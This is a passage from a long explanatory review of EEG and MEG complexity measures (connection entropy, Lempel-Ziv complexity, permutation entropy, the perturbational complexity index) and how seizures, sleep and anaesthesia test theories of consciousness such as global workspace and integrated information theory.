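| 2 | 990 | 6.9 |
| 22 | about 4.1 × 10^12 | 29.0 |
| 43 | 990 | 6.9 |
| 45 | 1 | 0 |

Two connected pairs give the same score as 43, which leave two unconnected, because there are as many ways to choose two pairs to connect as two to leave unconnected. Too little and too much synchrony therefore score alike, as the coordination account requires.

A typical MEG recording has 144 channels and 10,296 pairs, and the factorials are too large for ordinary software. The researchers used an approximation instead:

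S ≈ N ln(N ÷ (N − p)) − p ln(p ÷ (N − p))

The approximation works well for large networks but less well for small ones. With ten channels and 22 connected pairs, it gives an entropy of 31.2, while the exact value is 29.0.

The team applied the measure to nine people, four recorded during seizures and five during sleep. In the generalised seizures, more pairs were connected than before the seizure, so S fell. One patient with temporal lobe epilepsy stayed alert for the first ten seconds of a seizure. During those seconds S was close to its pre-seizure level, and it dropped once the seizure had generalised and the patient had stopped responding. In a patient with frontal lobe epilepsy whose seizure did not generalise, S hardly changed.

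In sleep, S was lowest in the deepest stage and usually close to its waking level in REM sleep, the stage most associated with vivid dreams. S sometimes fell in sleep because too few pairs were connected, so the group found that the number of connected pairs could depart from its waking level in either direction.

### Why a low count is weak evidence

The choice of threshold largely determines the main result. Guevara Erra and colleagues set each person's threshold at that person's average synchrony while awake with open eyes. If the pairs are spread fairly evenly around this average, about half of them will be above it. That puts the waking brain near the top of the entropy curve, so a state with clearly more or less synchrony has to score lower. The researchers acknowledge that their choice gives waking the maximum entropy in advance.

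They also tried a threshold taken from artificial signals, made by scrambling the phases of the real ones. The results stayed the same because synchrony among the scrambled signals was close to that in the waking brain. But if scrambled signals have about as many connected pairs as a waking brain, they also score near the maximum, even though their channels are not coordinated with one another.

The second difficulty is that S depends only on p. With ten channels, 22 connections could form a tight cluster of seven channels with a single link to the other three, or they could spread across all ten, and S would be 29.0 either way. It would also be 29.0 if the brain stayed in one fixed pattern for an hour, because the formula counts every possible arrangement, whether or not it occurs. Several members of the group accept part of this criticism. Perez Velazquez, Mateos and colleagues (2024) write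 in *Unifying biophysical consciousness theories with MaxCon* that calculating p alone may be enough, and that the assumption of equally likely connections is far from reality.

Another weakness of the measure is that S fell well below its open-eyed level when people closed their eyes, sometimes as low as in the deepest sleep, although they were still conscious. Perez Velazquez and colleagues reply that the measure reflects how well the brain is set up to process the senses as well as how conscious it is. That may be true, but then a low S during a seizure is poor evidence that the patient is unaware.

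The four patients with seizures each had a different kind of epilepsy. The one who stayed alert for ten seconds is the most interesting, but a single case cannot show how often S and responsiveness fall together.

### Lempel-Ziv complexity

Lempel-Ziv complexity measures how hard it is to compress a string of symbols. Software reads the string from left to right and copies as much as it can from what has already appeared. Each piece ends at the first symbol that breaks the copy, and the complexity is the number of pieces. Mateos, Wennberg and colleagues (2017), in *Consciousness as a global property of brain dynamic activity*, use two short examples, which divide like this:

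- 01010101 becomes 0 · 1 · 010101, so its complexity is 3. After the first two digits, everything else is a copy of "01".
- 11010001 becomes 1 · 10 · 100 · 01, so its complexity is 4. In the third piece, "10" has appeared before but "100" has not.

Both strings contain four 0s and four 1s, so counting the digits would not distinguish them. The second string is harder to compress because of the order of its digits.

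Longer strings have more pieces, and a string with very few 1s has fewer pieces than a balanced one. Researchers correct for both:

c = K × log₂L ÷ (L × H)

K is the number of pieces and L is the length of the string. H is the entropy of the digits, −q log₂q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q), where q is the share of 1s. H is 1 when 0s and 1s are equally common and approaches 0 as either becomes rare. *Assessing the state of consciousness for individual patients using complex, statistical stimuli* reports that c came out at 1 for long random strings. The correction does not work for very short strings, such as the two examples above, which would score 1.1 and 1.5.

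Random strings score highest because they contain the fewest repeated patterns to copy. One rat study, *State-Dependent and Bandwidth-Specific Effects of Ketamine and Propofol on Electroencephalographic Complexity*, uses shuffled copies of its own data to set the maximum score. In *Decoding the circuitry of consciousness*, Modolo, Hassan and colleagues (2020) call it a conceptual flaw that randomness scores highest, and suggest that measures that peak between order and randomness may suit consciousness better. They add that a real brain is unlikely to be fully random, since its wiring always imposes some structure.

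Mateos and colleagues used Lempel-Ziv complexity to improve on the connection count. Twenty channels form 190 pairs, and at each moment some of those pairs are connected. The team treated each complete pattern of connections as one letter and measured the complexity of the sequence of letters. A brain that stays in one pattern, or repeats a short cycle of patterns, gets a low score even if half its pairs are connected.

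The study covered 27 people: ten patients with seizures, five during sleep, two in a coma, and ten healthy people for comparison. Complexity was lower during seizures than between them, most clearly for slow rhythms. One patient's seizure generalised about 30 seconds after it began, and the patient lost consciousness at that point. For rhythms around 5 cycles a second, complexity fell only when the seizure generalised. The result depended on the frequency, which the team illustrates with a different trace at 15 cycles a second.

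This patient shows that abnormal activity in part of the brain need not lower complexity measured across all the channels. But when the seizure generalised, it reached more channels, which could have lowered the overall score whether or not the patient lost awareness. A stronger test would measure complexity during a widespread discharge that spares awareness, such as the bursts of spike-and-wave during which the two women kept counting their breaths.

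Both coma patients had brain damage from lack of oxygen, and both scored below the healthy group. This is encouraging because their EEGs looked quite different. One had continuous alpha waves, which are common in people who are awake and relaxed, and the other had bursts of activity separated by near silence. However, the healthy recordings came from a separate public database, and Mateos and colleagues warn that the score depends on how often the equipment samples the signal.

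The results for sleep were less consistent. In the sleeper whose data the team shows in detail, S was lower than in waking at every frequency, but complexity was lower only at 3 cycles a second, the lowest frequency tested. The team suggests the sleeping brain is still processing information unconsciously, for example to store memories. Some of the sleepers may also have been dreaming, since people often report experiences when woken. On either explanation, high complexity alone does not show that someone is aware of their surroundings. The team thinks its measures may reflect healthy brain function more than consciousness itself.

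### Permutation entropy in focal seizures

El Youssef and colleagues asked whether complexity differs between focal seizures that alter consciousness and focal seizures that spare it. They used permutation entropy, which measures how evenly a signal's runs of three readings are spread over the six shapes that Dheer and colleagues used for mutual information:

H = −[sum over all shapes of p(π) × log p(π)] ÷ log 6

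Here π is one of the six shapes and p(π) is the share of runs that have it. H is 1 if all six shapes are equally common and 0 if only one occurs. A smooth, slow wave is nearly always either rising or falling across three closely spaced readings, so almost all runs have one of two shapes and H is about 0.39.

The team analysed 36 temporal lobe seizures in 16 patients who had electrodes deep in the brain, leaving out seizures that became convulsions. On the Consciousness Seizure Scale, patients stayed conscious in nine seizures, while their consciousness was moderately altered in seven and profoundly altered in 20. For each seizure, the researchers averaged permutation entropy over all channels and measured how far it fell below its level before the seizure.

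Entropy hardly changed in the seizures that preserved consciousness and fell most in those that altered it profoundly. A cutoff of 0.135 for the fall separated these two groups perfectly, but seizures that altered consciousness moderately lay on both sides of it. The fall was mostly limited to the temporal lobes when patients stayed aware and reached many areas in both hemispheres when they did not. How long entropy took to reach its lowest point was unrelated to the consciousness score.

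The researchers chose the cutoff using the same seizures they then sorted with it, so the perfect separation is weaker evidence than it appears. The comparison is also mostly between different people. The nine seizures with preserved consciousness came from five patients and the 20 with profound loss of consciousness came from 11, with only one patient having both kinds. Two patients had nine of the 20. The statistical model allowed for differences between patients, but it cannot fully make up for so little overlap, especially since surgeons had placed each patient's electrodes differently. Some patients had too few electrodes in the parietal lobe and some had none in the thalamus, the areas that matter most to the Marseille group's explanation.

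Permutation entropy also does not directly measure coordination, because the software analyses each channel separately. Entropy could fall across the cortex because distant areas have become too synchronous, as Arthuis and colleagues propose, or because the cortex has entered the slow waves that the Yale group describes. A fall in entropy therefore does not distinguish between these two explanations of focal seizures.

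Another problem with permutation entropy is that it would probably be low in many conscious people whose EEGs contain large slow waves. Sarasso, Casali and colleagues (2021) list examples of such people in *Consciousness and complexity*, including people who have taken the drugs atropine or tiagabine and some children with Angelman syndrome, a rare genetic disorder.

Findings in absence epilepsy are mixed. El Youssef and colleagues cite a study of Strasbourg rats in which permutation entropy fell gradually before each seizure, which fits the slow changes that McCafferty's group saw. They also cite a study in which patients had lower entropy than healthy people towards the back of the head but higher entropy over the frontal and temporal areas. This pattern appeared both during and between seizures, so it may reflect the disorder more than lost awareness.

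In *Measures of Entropy and Complexity in altered states of consciousness*, Mateos, Guevara Erra and colleagues (2017) measured permutation entropy in what appear to be the same nine people as in the connection-counting study. In the patient with frontal lobe epilepsy, permutation entropy fell clearly in the left frontal and temporal channels, where the seizure spread, and only slightly at the back of the head. This agrees with the results from temporal lobe seizures, but it comes from only one patient.

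### Muscle activity and mixed signals

Scalp recordings can make any of these measures misleading. Each electrode picks up activity from a large patch of cortex, so neighbouring electrodes partly record the same cells. Their signals will be synchronous even if the activity in the areas beneath them is unrelated. Scalp voltages are also measured relative to a reference electrode, so any activity at the reference appears in every channel.

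Guevara Erra and colleagues reduced both effects in their scalp data with a Laplacian, a calculation that in effect subtracts what each electrode shares with its neighbours. They did not apply it to the MEG signals, although neighbouring MEG sensors also record overlapping signals. Electrodes inside the skull are much less affected by mixing but cover fewer areas. Mateos and colleagues think this is why seizures lowered complexity less in those recordings than in MEG.

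Muscles add fast, irregular activity to a scalp recording, which raises its complexity because it is hard to compress. Muscles relax in deep sleep and under many anaesthetics, and this could partly explain why complexity falls in those states. During a convulsion, strong contractions can make many channels jump together, which can be mistaken for synchronous brain activity. Researchers can filter out the fastest frequencies and use statistical methods to separate muscle activity from brain activity, but they cannot be sure of removing all of it.

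### Measuring the brain's response to a pulse

All these measures use recordings of the brain's spontaneous activity, so they cannot show whether its areas influence one another. A recording of twenty radios tuned to different stations would be very complex, even though the radios do not affect one another. Sarasso and colleagues argue that the best way to find out whether the parts of a system interact is to disturb one part and see what happens in the others.

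Researchers do this with transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), in which a coil held against the head sends a brief magnetic pulse into the cortex. They calculate the perturbational complexity index (PCI) from the response:

1. They deliver many pulses to one place and record the EEG, with at least 60 electrodes according to *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG*.
2. They average the responses, so that activity unrelated to the pulse mostly cancels out.
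3. They estimate which parts of the cortex produced the averaged signal.
4. For each part and each moment, over about 300 milliseconds, they write 1 if the activity differs significantly from its level before the pulse and 0 if it does not.
5. They join the resulting grid of 1s and 0s into one long string and compress it.

The formula, as Breyton, Fousek and colleagues (2025) give it in *Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms*, is

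PCI = K ÷ (L × H ÷ log₂L)

K, L and H mean the same as before, so this is the corrected Lempel-Ziv complexity of the response. If the pulse affects only the cortex under the coil, most of the grid is empty and compresses easily. If it sets off the same wave everywhere, the rows are nearly identical and also compress easily. A high score requires a response that spreads to other areas and develops differently in each. Researchers usually stimulate several places and, as *Thermodynamics of consciousness* explains, keep the highest score.

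Modolo and colleagues direct their objection about randomness at this index in particular, because a random grid would score highest. The objection is weaker here than for spontaneous activity, because the averaging and the statistical test should remove random activity.

The usual cutoff for consciousness on the perturbational complexity index is 0.31. *Evaluating the Effect of Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation on Disorders of Consciousness* cites ranges of 0.19 to 0.31 for patients in a vegetative state, who are awake but show no sign of awareness, and 0.32 to 0.49 for minimally conscious patients, who show small but definite signs. In *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients*, the index detected 92% of minimally conscious patients, close to the 94.7% in earlier work.

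Some patients in a vegetative state also score high on the index. They may be aware but unable to show it, or the index may be wrong about them, and there is no independent way to check which.

### Anaesthesia and psychedelic drugs

Sarasso and colleagues reviewed 182 studies that applied measures of complexity to states such as sleep, anaesthesia, coma and seizures. Every study that compared conscious with unconscious people found higher complexity in the conscious ones. This agreement is impressive given how varied the methods were, though journals may be less likely to publish studies that find no difference. Only 23 of the studies stimulated the brain directly. The other 159 just recorded its activity, so most of this evidence cannot distinguish areas that interact from areas that are merely active in different ways.

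Anaesthetics make a good test because they do not all remove experience. Breyton and colleagues analysed recordings from 15 healthy people, five under each of propofol, xenon and ketamine. All were unresponsive. After waking, those given propofol or xenon reported no experience under the drug, while those given ketamine reported vivid dreams.

| Measurement under anaesthesia | Propofol | Xenon | Ketamine |
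|---|---|---|---|
| Experience reported on waking | None | None | Dreams |
| PCI | Lower than awake | Lower than awake | Above 0.31, as when awake |
| Lempel-Ziv complexity of spontaneous EEG | Lower in all five | Lower in three, unclear in two | Lower in two, higher in two, unclear in one |
| Fluidity | Lower in all five | Lower in all five | Inconsistent |
| Number of distinct activity patterns | Lower in all five | Lower in all five | Lower in all five |

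The PCI matched the reports in every case. Fluidity, which measures how much the pattern of links between channels changes over time, also matched them when the researchers compared everyone on one scale. Spontaneous Lempel-Ziv complexity was less reliable. *Complexity of Multi-Dimensional Spontaneous EEG Decreases during Propofol Induced General Anaesthesia* also reports that it falls under propofol, but the overlap under xenon shows that it can miss a loss of experience that the PCI detects.

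The number of distinct activity patterns fell in all 15 people, including the five who were dreaming, so it seems to track anaesthesia, or being cut off from the surroundings, rather than whether someone is having experiences. Testing only propofol and xenon would not have shown this.

Breyton and colleagues also built a computer model of 84 connected brain regions. The regions acted almost independently when the connections were weak and settled into a fixed pattern when they were strong. A simulated pulse increased complexity most at an intermediate strength, by up to five times, and fluidity peaked at about the same point. Spontaneous Lempel-Ziv complexity, however, rose sharply as the connections passed that strength and stayed high when they were too strong. In the model, at least, the response to a pulse was a better guide to coordination than the complexity of spontaneous activity.

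Studies of psychedelic drugs test the opposite possibility, that complexity can rise without a matching change in awareness. In *TMS-EEG and resting-state EEG applied to altered states of consciousness*, Ort, Smallridge and colleagues (2023) gave 22 healthy volunteers psilocybin and a placebo in sessions two weeks apart. The volunteers' spontaneous Lempel-Ziv complexity was higher on psilocybin than on the placebo when their eyes were closed, but not significantly different when their eyes were open. The PCI did not change significantly at any of the three places the team stimulated. An earlier study of low-dose ketamine had also found higher spontaneous complexity without a significant change in the PCI.

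Psilocybin probably raised complexity only when the volunteers closed their eyes because it weakened their alpha rhythm. Closing the eyes normally strengthens this rhythm, and a regular rhythm is easy to compress. Complexity therefore fell when volunteers on the placebo closed their eyes, but not when those on psilocybin did. If spontaneous complexity measured how aware people are, the drug would have made them more aware only with their eyes closed, which is hard to believe. The strengthening of the alpha rhythm may also explain why S dropped so far when the people in the connection-counting study closed their eyes.

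The volunteers' ratings of their experiences rose on ten of 11 questionnaire scales, including those for imagery and a feeling of unity. The complexity measures correlated weakly or moderately at best with these ratings. Complexity may help show whether someone is having experiences, but so far it has not been a good guide to what those experiences are like or how intense they feel.

Ort and colleagues suggest that spontaneous activity became more varied because brain areas had become more independent of one another. This could count against the coordination account, since awareness persisted. However, the steady PCI suggests that the areas could still influence each other in complex ways. The study found no difference in PCI in 22 people, which doesn't rule out a small change.

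### Applying the index to seizures and faints

The PCI comes closest to measuring coordination, but it is very hard to use in the cases where it would be most informative. Ort and colleagues delivered 200 pulses at each site, 2 to 2.5 seconds apart, which took about seven minutes. At that rate, a typical absence seizure lasts long enough for three pulses and a typical convulsion for about 35. The brain's state also changes throughout a convulsion, and a faint is even shorter than a convulsion. A newer version of the index needs fewer electrodes and much less computing, but researchers still have to average many responses.

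Researchers could combine pulses from many short seizures in the same patient, if the seizures were similar enough. In patients who already have electrodes inside the skull, they could also send single electrical pulses through the electrodes, as researchers did in other states in some of the studies Sarasso and colleagues reviewed.

Absence status may be the best opportunity to test the coordination account, because it can last for hours and leaves some people clouded but others almost normal. If the response to a pulse was simple in the clouded patients and complex in the alert ones, the account would be much better supported than it is now. A simple response in patients who were clearly alert would count heavily against it.

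## How theories of consciousness use these cases

Many seizures stop people from responding while their neurons keep firing, which makes them a demanding test for any theory of consciousness, but few theorists have worked through it in detail. In *Theoretical Models of Consciousness*, Sattin, Magnani and colleagues (2021) found 29 theories in articles published between 2007 and 2017 and scored how thoroughly the articles dealt with clinical matters such as loss of consciousness in epilepsy. Articles on only two of the theories got the top score. Some well-known theorists mention seizures only to illustrate a claim they reached on other grounds, so for each theory we should ask whether a seizure or a faint could have counted against it.

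### Penfield's centre below the cortex

Wilder Penfield operated on people with epilepsy while they were awake, and they went on talking when he removed large pieces of their cortex. An absence seizure, by contrast, interrupts a child's awareness immediately, and its EEG discharge appears over both hemispheres at the same time. By the 1950s, Penfield and his colleague Herbert Jasper had concluded that the discharge must start in a structure connected to both hemispheres, and that this structure brings the brain's activity together. They placed this "centrencephalic system" in the thalamus and upper brainstem. Penfield thought it worked through the cortex and could not support experience alone.

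In 2007, the neuroscientist Björn Merker argued that the upper brainstem can support a simple kind of consciousness without the cortex. He pointed to children born with hydranencephaly, who have very little cortex. Many of them smile, fuss and respond to familiar people. Some also have absence seizures, and their parents can tell when the child has "gone" and when the child is back. This suggests that the children are aware between seizures, but the seizures may interrupt only their responsiveness. Most of the children also have some remaining cortex, so these cases don't establish that consciousness is possible without it.

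Penfield's original argument depends on where the seizure starts, and recordings from rats count against it because they show the seizure starting in the cortex. A defender can answer that the seizure only has to disable the centre he proposed, wherever it starts, and that very short discharges that stay in a rat's cortex have no visible effect on behaviour.

Other theorists accept that people need these deep structures to be conscious but deny that the structures do the integrating. Giulio Tononi, in *An information integration theory of consciousness* (2004), compares the brainstem's arousal system to an external on-switch. In one of his simulations, eight cortex-like elements integrated 61 bits of information among themselves. (One bit is the information gained from a fair coin toss.) When he measured them together with a ninth element that sent signals to all of them, as the arousal system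 does, the nine integrated only 10 bits. On his theory, the ninth element therefore lies outside the conscious system, although it can turn that system on. This argument answers Penfield only for someone who already accepts the theory, because the result follows from how Tononi defines integration.

The network inhibition hypothesis is a milder, later version of Penfield's view. It holds that the deep structures keep the cortex awake, while the cortex does the integrating. Some patients improved when a device stimulated the thalamus during their seizures. This fits both views, since patients would recover whether the stimulation restored integration in the deep structures or only their ability to keep the cortex awake.

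### The global workspace

According to global workspace theory, the brain handles most information locally and unconsciously. Information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, so that many areas can use it for speech, memory or decisions. Stanislas Dehaene, Jean-Pierre Changeux and others developed this psychological idea into a claim about neurons. In their version, as Tononi (2005) summarises it, cells with long fibres broadcast the information, and these cells are most common in the prefrontal, anterior cingulate and parietal areas. The cells become active together in an all-or-none step called ignition.

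In *The Global Workspace (GW) Theory of Consciousness and Epilepsy*, Bartolomei and Naccache (2011) use temporal lobe seizures to test the global workspace theory. If consciousness comes from coherent activity across distant brain areas, people should gain or lose it when that coherence changes abruptly. The Marseille recordings showed such a change, but synchrony between the thalamus and distant areas of cortex unexpectedly rose as patients lost awareness. Bartolomei and Naccache propose that activity in these areas became too alike. A workspace can hold a face, a voice or a plan only if its activity differs for each, which is impossible when the network is locked into one pattern. Conscious processing would therefore need coherence between a minimum and a maximum.

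The proposal is reasonable, but its upper limit on synchrony comes from the same seizures it is meant to explain. A fall in synchrony would also have fitted the theory, because poorly synchronised brain areas cannot share information. The proposal would be easier to test if researchers set the upper and lower limits in advance, for example from recordings of healthy sleep and waking, and then checked whether synchrony in new seizures crosses them when patients lose awareness.

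Some of the evidence on responsiveness supports the idea of an all-or-none step. In most absence seizures that Guo's team recorded, children responded to nearly all targets or to hardly any. The loss of late but not early responses to sound in rats is also what one would expect if local processing continued but broadcasting failed.

Focal seizures fit less well. The Yale group's mice often responded to some sounds and missed others during a single seizure, and many patients get middling scores on the Consciousness Seizure Scale. A defender can say that the workspace was switching on and off during those seizures, or that the scale adds up scores for several abilities that can fail separately. El Youssef and colleagues similarly suggest that their group of seizures with moderate scores was so mixed that some could behave like seizures that spare consciousness and others like those that remove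 it.

Dheer's patient is harder for the theory to explain, because the seizure with far more synchrony left this person less impaired. However, Dheer's team measured synchrony inside the temporal lobe, and the theory is mainly about the frontal and parietal cortex. The theory could also be right even if the Marseille explanation is wrong. If the seizure instead puts the frontal and parietal cortex into a sleep-like state, as the Yale group believes, the workspace still fails. This makes the theory hard to refute with focal seizures.

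### Integrated information and the dynamic core

Tononi's theory, now called integrated information theory (IIT), starts from the idea that each experience rules out a vast number of others and is a single whole. A digital camera with a million light sensors can also enter a vast number of states, but each sensor works independently, so cutting the chip into separate sensors would not change the picture. Tononi concludes that a conscious system needs both many possible states and parts that depend on one another. He identifies the amount of consciousness with the amount of information the system integrates, written Φ (phi).

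To calculate Φ in the 2004 version, a researcher divides the system into two parts, A and B, feeds random activity into A's outputs, and measures how much B's response depends on it:

EI(A→B) = H(A) + H(B) − H(A,B)

EI stands for effective information. H(A) and H(B) are the entropies of the two parts in bits, and H(A,B) is the entropy of both taken together. Suppose A and B are single cells that can fire or stay silent, and A does each half the time:

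- If B copies A, H(A) and H(B) are both 1. The pair has only two possible states, so H(A,B) is also 1, and EI is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit.
- If B fires at random and ignores A, the pair has four possible states. H(A,B) is 2, and EI is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0.
- If B fires constantly whatever A does, B has no entropy, and EI is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0.

The researcher then does the same from B to A, adds the two results, and repeats this for every way of dividing the system. Φ is the total for the weakest division, which is chosen after correcting for the size of the parts. Φ is zero both for cells that fire independently and for cells that fire without pause. The theory can therefore explain unconsciousness in a very active brain as the result of groups of neurons firing without affecting one another.

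Tononi and Gerald Edelman had made a similar argument in 1998. They proposed that consciousness depends on a "dynamic core", a changing cluster of neuron groups, mostly in the cortex and thalamus, that interact strongly within a fraction of a second and can enter a great many states. In a generalised seizure, most neurons fire together or fall silent together. The core can then enter very few states, even though the neurons are highly active.

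The early evidence for applying this to seizures was thin. The 2004 paper's abstract lists generalised seizures among the facts the theory explains, but the paper explains them in one appendix sentence, which cites unpublished results and gives no figures. In 2005 Tononi again cited unpublished simulations, in which extremely high, nearly synchronous activity reduced integration. The closest published figures from 2004 concern wiring. A network of eight elements, each with its own pattern of connections, integrated 74 bits. Spreading the same connections evenly, so that the elements lost their specialised roles, reduced this to 20 bits. Splitting the network into four separate modules also left at most 20 bits.

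A later model resembles a seizure more closely. *Integrated Information in Discrete Dynamical Systems* (2008) describes four small networks in which an element fires if it receives at least two signals. Integrated information was highest when an intermediate number of elements were firing. When all of them fired, it was zero because the whole network carried no more information about its previous state than its parts did separately. When none fired, it was low but not zero.

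### What integrated information theory implies about silence

*Qualia* (2009) explains that a silent network still generates a small amount of information because an element's silence rules out the earlier states that would have made it fire. In one example, silent elements generated 4 bits. Tononi had already concluded in 2004 that a brain in which no neuron was firing would still be conscious, perhaps of nothing going on, if its neurons were ready to respond in different ways to different inputs.

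On this theory, someone in a deep faint is unconscious because the neurons lack the energy to respond, so the cortex can no longer enter different states. The cortex's silence alone does not explain the loss of awareness. Tononi makes the opposite point with another imaginary brain, in which electrodes make every neuron fire exactly as yours do now but the synapses between them are blocked. He predicts that this brain would have no experience.

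Recordings from absence seizures are harder for Tononi to explain. He described the activity in these seizures as extremely high and nearly synchronous over much of the cortex. But in awake rats, average firing fell during absences, and cells behaved very differently from one another. No recorded absence resembles a network with every element switched on. Convulsions come closer to that state, but Truccolo's team found similar variety among neurons in focal seizures.

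A defender of integrated information theory can explain absence seizures without claiming that cells fire uniformly, because Φ depends on how a system would respond to many different inputs. A network with low average firing may still have a very limited set of responses. In simulations of deep sleep by Tononi's group, any disturbance pushed the whole network into one of two states, with nearly all cells firing or nearly all silent, and the details of the disturbance soon disappeared. The same may happen in an absence seizure, since spike-and-wave activity also alternates between firing and quiet.

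Researchers could test this with different stimuli. In the flash experiment, the children's visual cortex still responded during an absence seizure, but every flash was the same. If a face, a house and a flash all produced the same later response during a seizure, that would support the theory. It would count against the theory if the responses differed clearly across much of the cortex while the child was unaware.

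Even in focal seizures, EEG complexity does not always fall. Christophe Jouny and colleagues reported in 2010 that, by one measure, EEG signals became more complex early in such seizures. This does not directly contradict the theory, since a complex signal can come from areas that do not interact. But supporters should not cite the studies that found a fall in complexity as if it happened in all seizures.

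### Measuring integrated information in patients

In *Consciousness transitions during epilepsy seizures through the lens of integrated information theory*, Baglivo, Campora and colleagues (2024) tried to measure Φ directly in 26 focal seizures, recorded from six patients with electrodes inside the skull. Nobody can calculate Φ exactly for a human brain, so they used an approximation called Φ_AR. It measures how well the signals from a set of electrodes, taken together, predict one another a quarter of a second apart, minus what each of two groups of electrodes predicts alone.

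For each patient, the researchers compared six electrode contacts in areas where the seizure started or immediately spread with six contacts elsewhere. Outside the seizure area, the size of the change in Φ_AR at onset correlated strongly with the patient's score on the Consciousness Seizure Scale (r = 0.78). Inside the area, the correlation was weaker (r = 0.46), although Φ_AR changed more there. Signal power outside the seizure area also correlated more weakly with the scores, and the correlation was not statistically significant (r = 0.37). In one patient, Φ_AR fell abruptly and stayed low in a seizure with a score of 6, but not in a seizure with a score of 0.

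Baglivo and colleagues also found that, outside the seizure area, the division of electrode contacts into distinct clusters weakened more in seizures with profound loss of consciousness than in the others. They interpret this as a loss of specialisation combined with too much integration, which is close to what Bartolomei and Naccache propose based on workspace theory.

The correlation is impressive for such a crude measure, but all 26 seizures came from six patients, and seizures from one person tend to resemble each other. The team also compared the lowest value in a one-second window at onset with an average from ten minutes earlier. The lowest value of a fluctuating signal is usually below its average, so this comparison would usually show some fall even if nothing had changed. That alone could not produce the correlation with the scores, but the first second of a seizure may reflect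 how the seizure begins more than the state of the brain once awareness is lost.

The choice of measure also matters. In *Measuring Integrated Information*, Mediano, Seth and Barrett (2018) compared six candidate measures of Φ in simulated eight-node networks, and no two agreed consistently. The theory's definition of Φ has also changed. According to *Collapse of local circuit integrated information Φ during NREM sleep* (2026), Φ now measures how far a system's causal power over its own past and future depends on the whole and cannot come from its parts separately. This is very different from a statistical relation between electrode signals. *Illuminating consciousness* (2026) notes that some critics call the theory pseudoscience because they think no experiment could test its central claim that consciousness and integrated information are identical.

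### Synchrony as the glue of experience

When you look at a red ball rolling past, different groups of neurons respond to its colour, shape and movement, yet you see one object. In 1990 Francis Crick and Christof Koch suggested that the brain links these features when the neurons fire in step, about 40 times a second, and that this rhythm might underlie awareness. They drew on experiments by Wolf Singer's group. Cells some distance apart in the visual cortex of cats tended to fire in step when one long bar moved across the parts of the visual field they responded to, but not when two separate bars moved in opposite directions.

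Critics have used seizures to challenge the idea that neurons firing in step produce awareness, though neither Crick and Koch nor Singer based the idea on seizures. If it were right, a seizure that synchronizes much of the brain should increase awareness. Tononi wrote in 2005 that synchrony is neither sufficient nor necessary for consciousness. Absence seizures combine strong synchrony with little consciousness, and recordings from higher visual areas show consciousness with little synchrony.

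The objection works against the simplest version of the idea. A more careful version requires some cells to fire in step while others do not, because if the cells for every feature fired together, the brain could not tell one object from another. The rhythm also has to be fast, and the rhythm of an absence seizure repeats only about three times a second. On this reading, a seizure removes awareness because groups of cells no longer fire differently from one another.

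Findings about fast rhythms make this reply harder to defend. Dheer's team found that signals in the range of 30 to 80 cycles per second became more strongly related during seizures that impaired consciousness. Borjigin's group also found highly coherent gamma waves in rats whose hearts they had stopped. Defenders can point out that Dheer's result came from the area where the seizures began and that nobody knows what the rats experienced. But Singer's cats showed fast, selective synchrony under anaesthesia, so such synchrony evidently does not guarantee awareness.

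By 2003, Crick and Koch no longer thought that synchronised firing was sufficient for consciousness. They proposed instead that coalitions of neurons compete, and that the winning coalition determines what a person is conscious of. Synchrony might help a coalition to win. Other researchers still considered fast rhythms and long-distance synchrony possible signatures of consciousness, but *Consciousness in humans and non-human animals* (2013) reports that there was no consensus on any of them. Synchrony is still a plausible explanation of how brain areas communicate, but the evidence from seizures shows that it is not sufficient for awareness.

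### Consciousness as an electromagnetic field

Currents in neurons create an electromagnetic field, which an EEG records in part. The biologist Johnjoe McFadden and the neuroscientist Susan Pockett have each proposed that conscious experience is located in this field. The idea is appealing because signals from millions of cells already combine at every point in the field, so the brain would not need a special place to bring them together. McFadden adds that the field can influence when neurons fire, which would give consciousness an effect on behaviour.

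Fainting is easy to explain on this view because the field almost disappears. Seizures are a serious problem for it because neurons that act together produce a much stronger field than neurons that act separately, so the field is often strongest when a person is unaware. Guo's team also recorded very large waves in children who kept responding, so a strong field does not reliably remove awareness either.

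Field theorists can reply, as Pockett holds, that the field's pattern matters and its strength does not. A large, regular wave carries little information, just as a loud hum carries less than quiet speech. This reply is consistent, but it means that the pattern explains the loss of awareness, and the theory then agrees with integrated information theory about which seizures should remove awareness. It needs other evidence that the field matters, rather than the neurons that produce it. The best evidence would be a change in a person's experience after researchers altered the field without first altering the neurons' activity. Seizures cannot provide this evidence because the field and the neurons' firing change together.

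### Coherence among representations

In an EEG study, two signals are coherent if they keep a steady relation to each other, but in some recent theories, "coherence" means that mental representations fit together. If you see a friend on your left and hear their voice on your right, your brain has two conflicting representations, and it may resolve the conflict by treating the voice as an echo.

Consistency in what neurons represent and synchrony in when they fire are both kinds of coherence, but neither guarantees the other. Neurons that represent a consistent scene may fire at different times, and neurons in a seizure may fire in step while representing nothing.

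CIMC's *Foundational White Paper* sets out a theory of the second kind. CIMC is the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, the research group of the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach, and it wants to test the theory by building artificial systems. Safron, Klimaj and Sheikhbahaee, in *Integrated World Modeling Theory (IWMT) and the Human Consciousness Hypothesis (HCH)* (2026), summarise the group's hypothesis about human consciousness in three parts:

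- Consciousness appears early in development and helps a system to learn.
- It works like a conductor that maximises coherence. It finds representations that conflict, directs attention to them and reduces the conflict.
- It includes a perception of perceiving, which happens at the same time as the perception itself.

The arguments in both works concern learning, perception and action. Neither work uses fainting, seizures or sensory overload as evidence, so applying the hypothesis to those cases extends it. The natural extension is that a seizure stops the conductor from working, either by disabling the cells that implement it or by leaving it too few distinct representations to reconcile. This would fit absence and convulsive seizures, but so would almost any theory in which consciousness is a complicated process.

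Focal seizures are a better test of the idea that consciousness requires representations to agree. During déjà vu, which is common at the start of temporal lobe seizures, people may feel certain that they have lived through a moment before while knowing that they have not. The woman who heard familiar music that was not playing was plainly having an experience too. If consciousness required agreement, people in such states should be less aware. Bach's hypothesis avoids this difficulty because it identifies consciousness with the effort to reduce conflict, so conflict should attract attention. But the hypothesis is then incomplete without an account of how much conflict the process can handle. There is no good evidence that overwhelming, contradictory stimulation ends awareness, though one might expect it to defeat the process.

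### Safron's integrated world modelling theory

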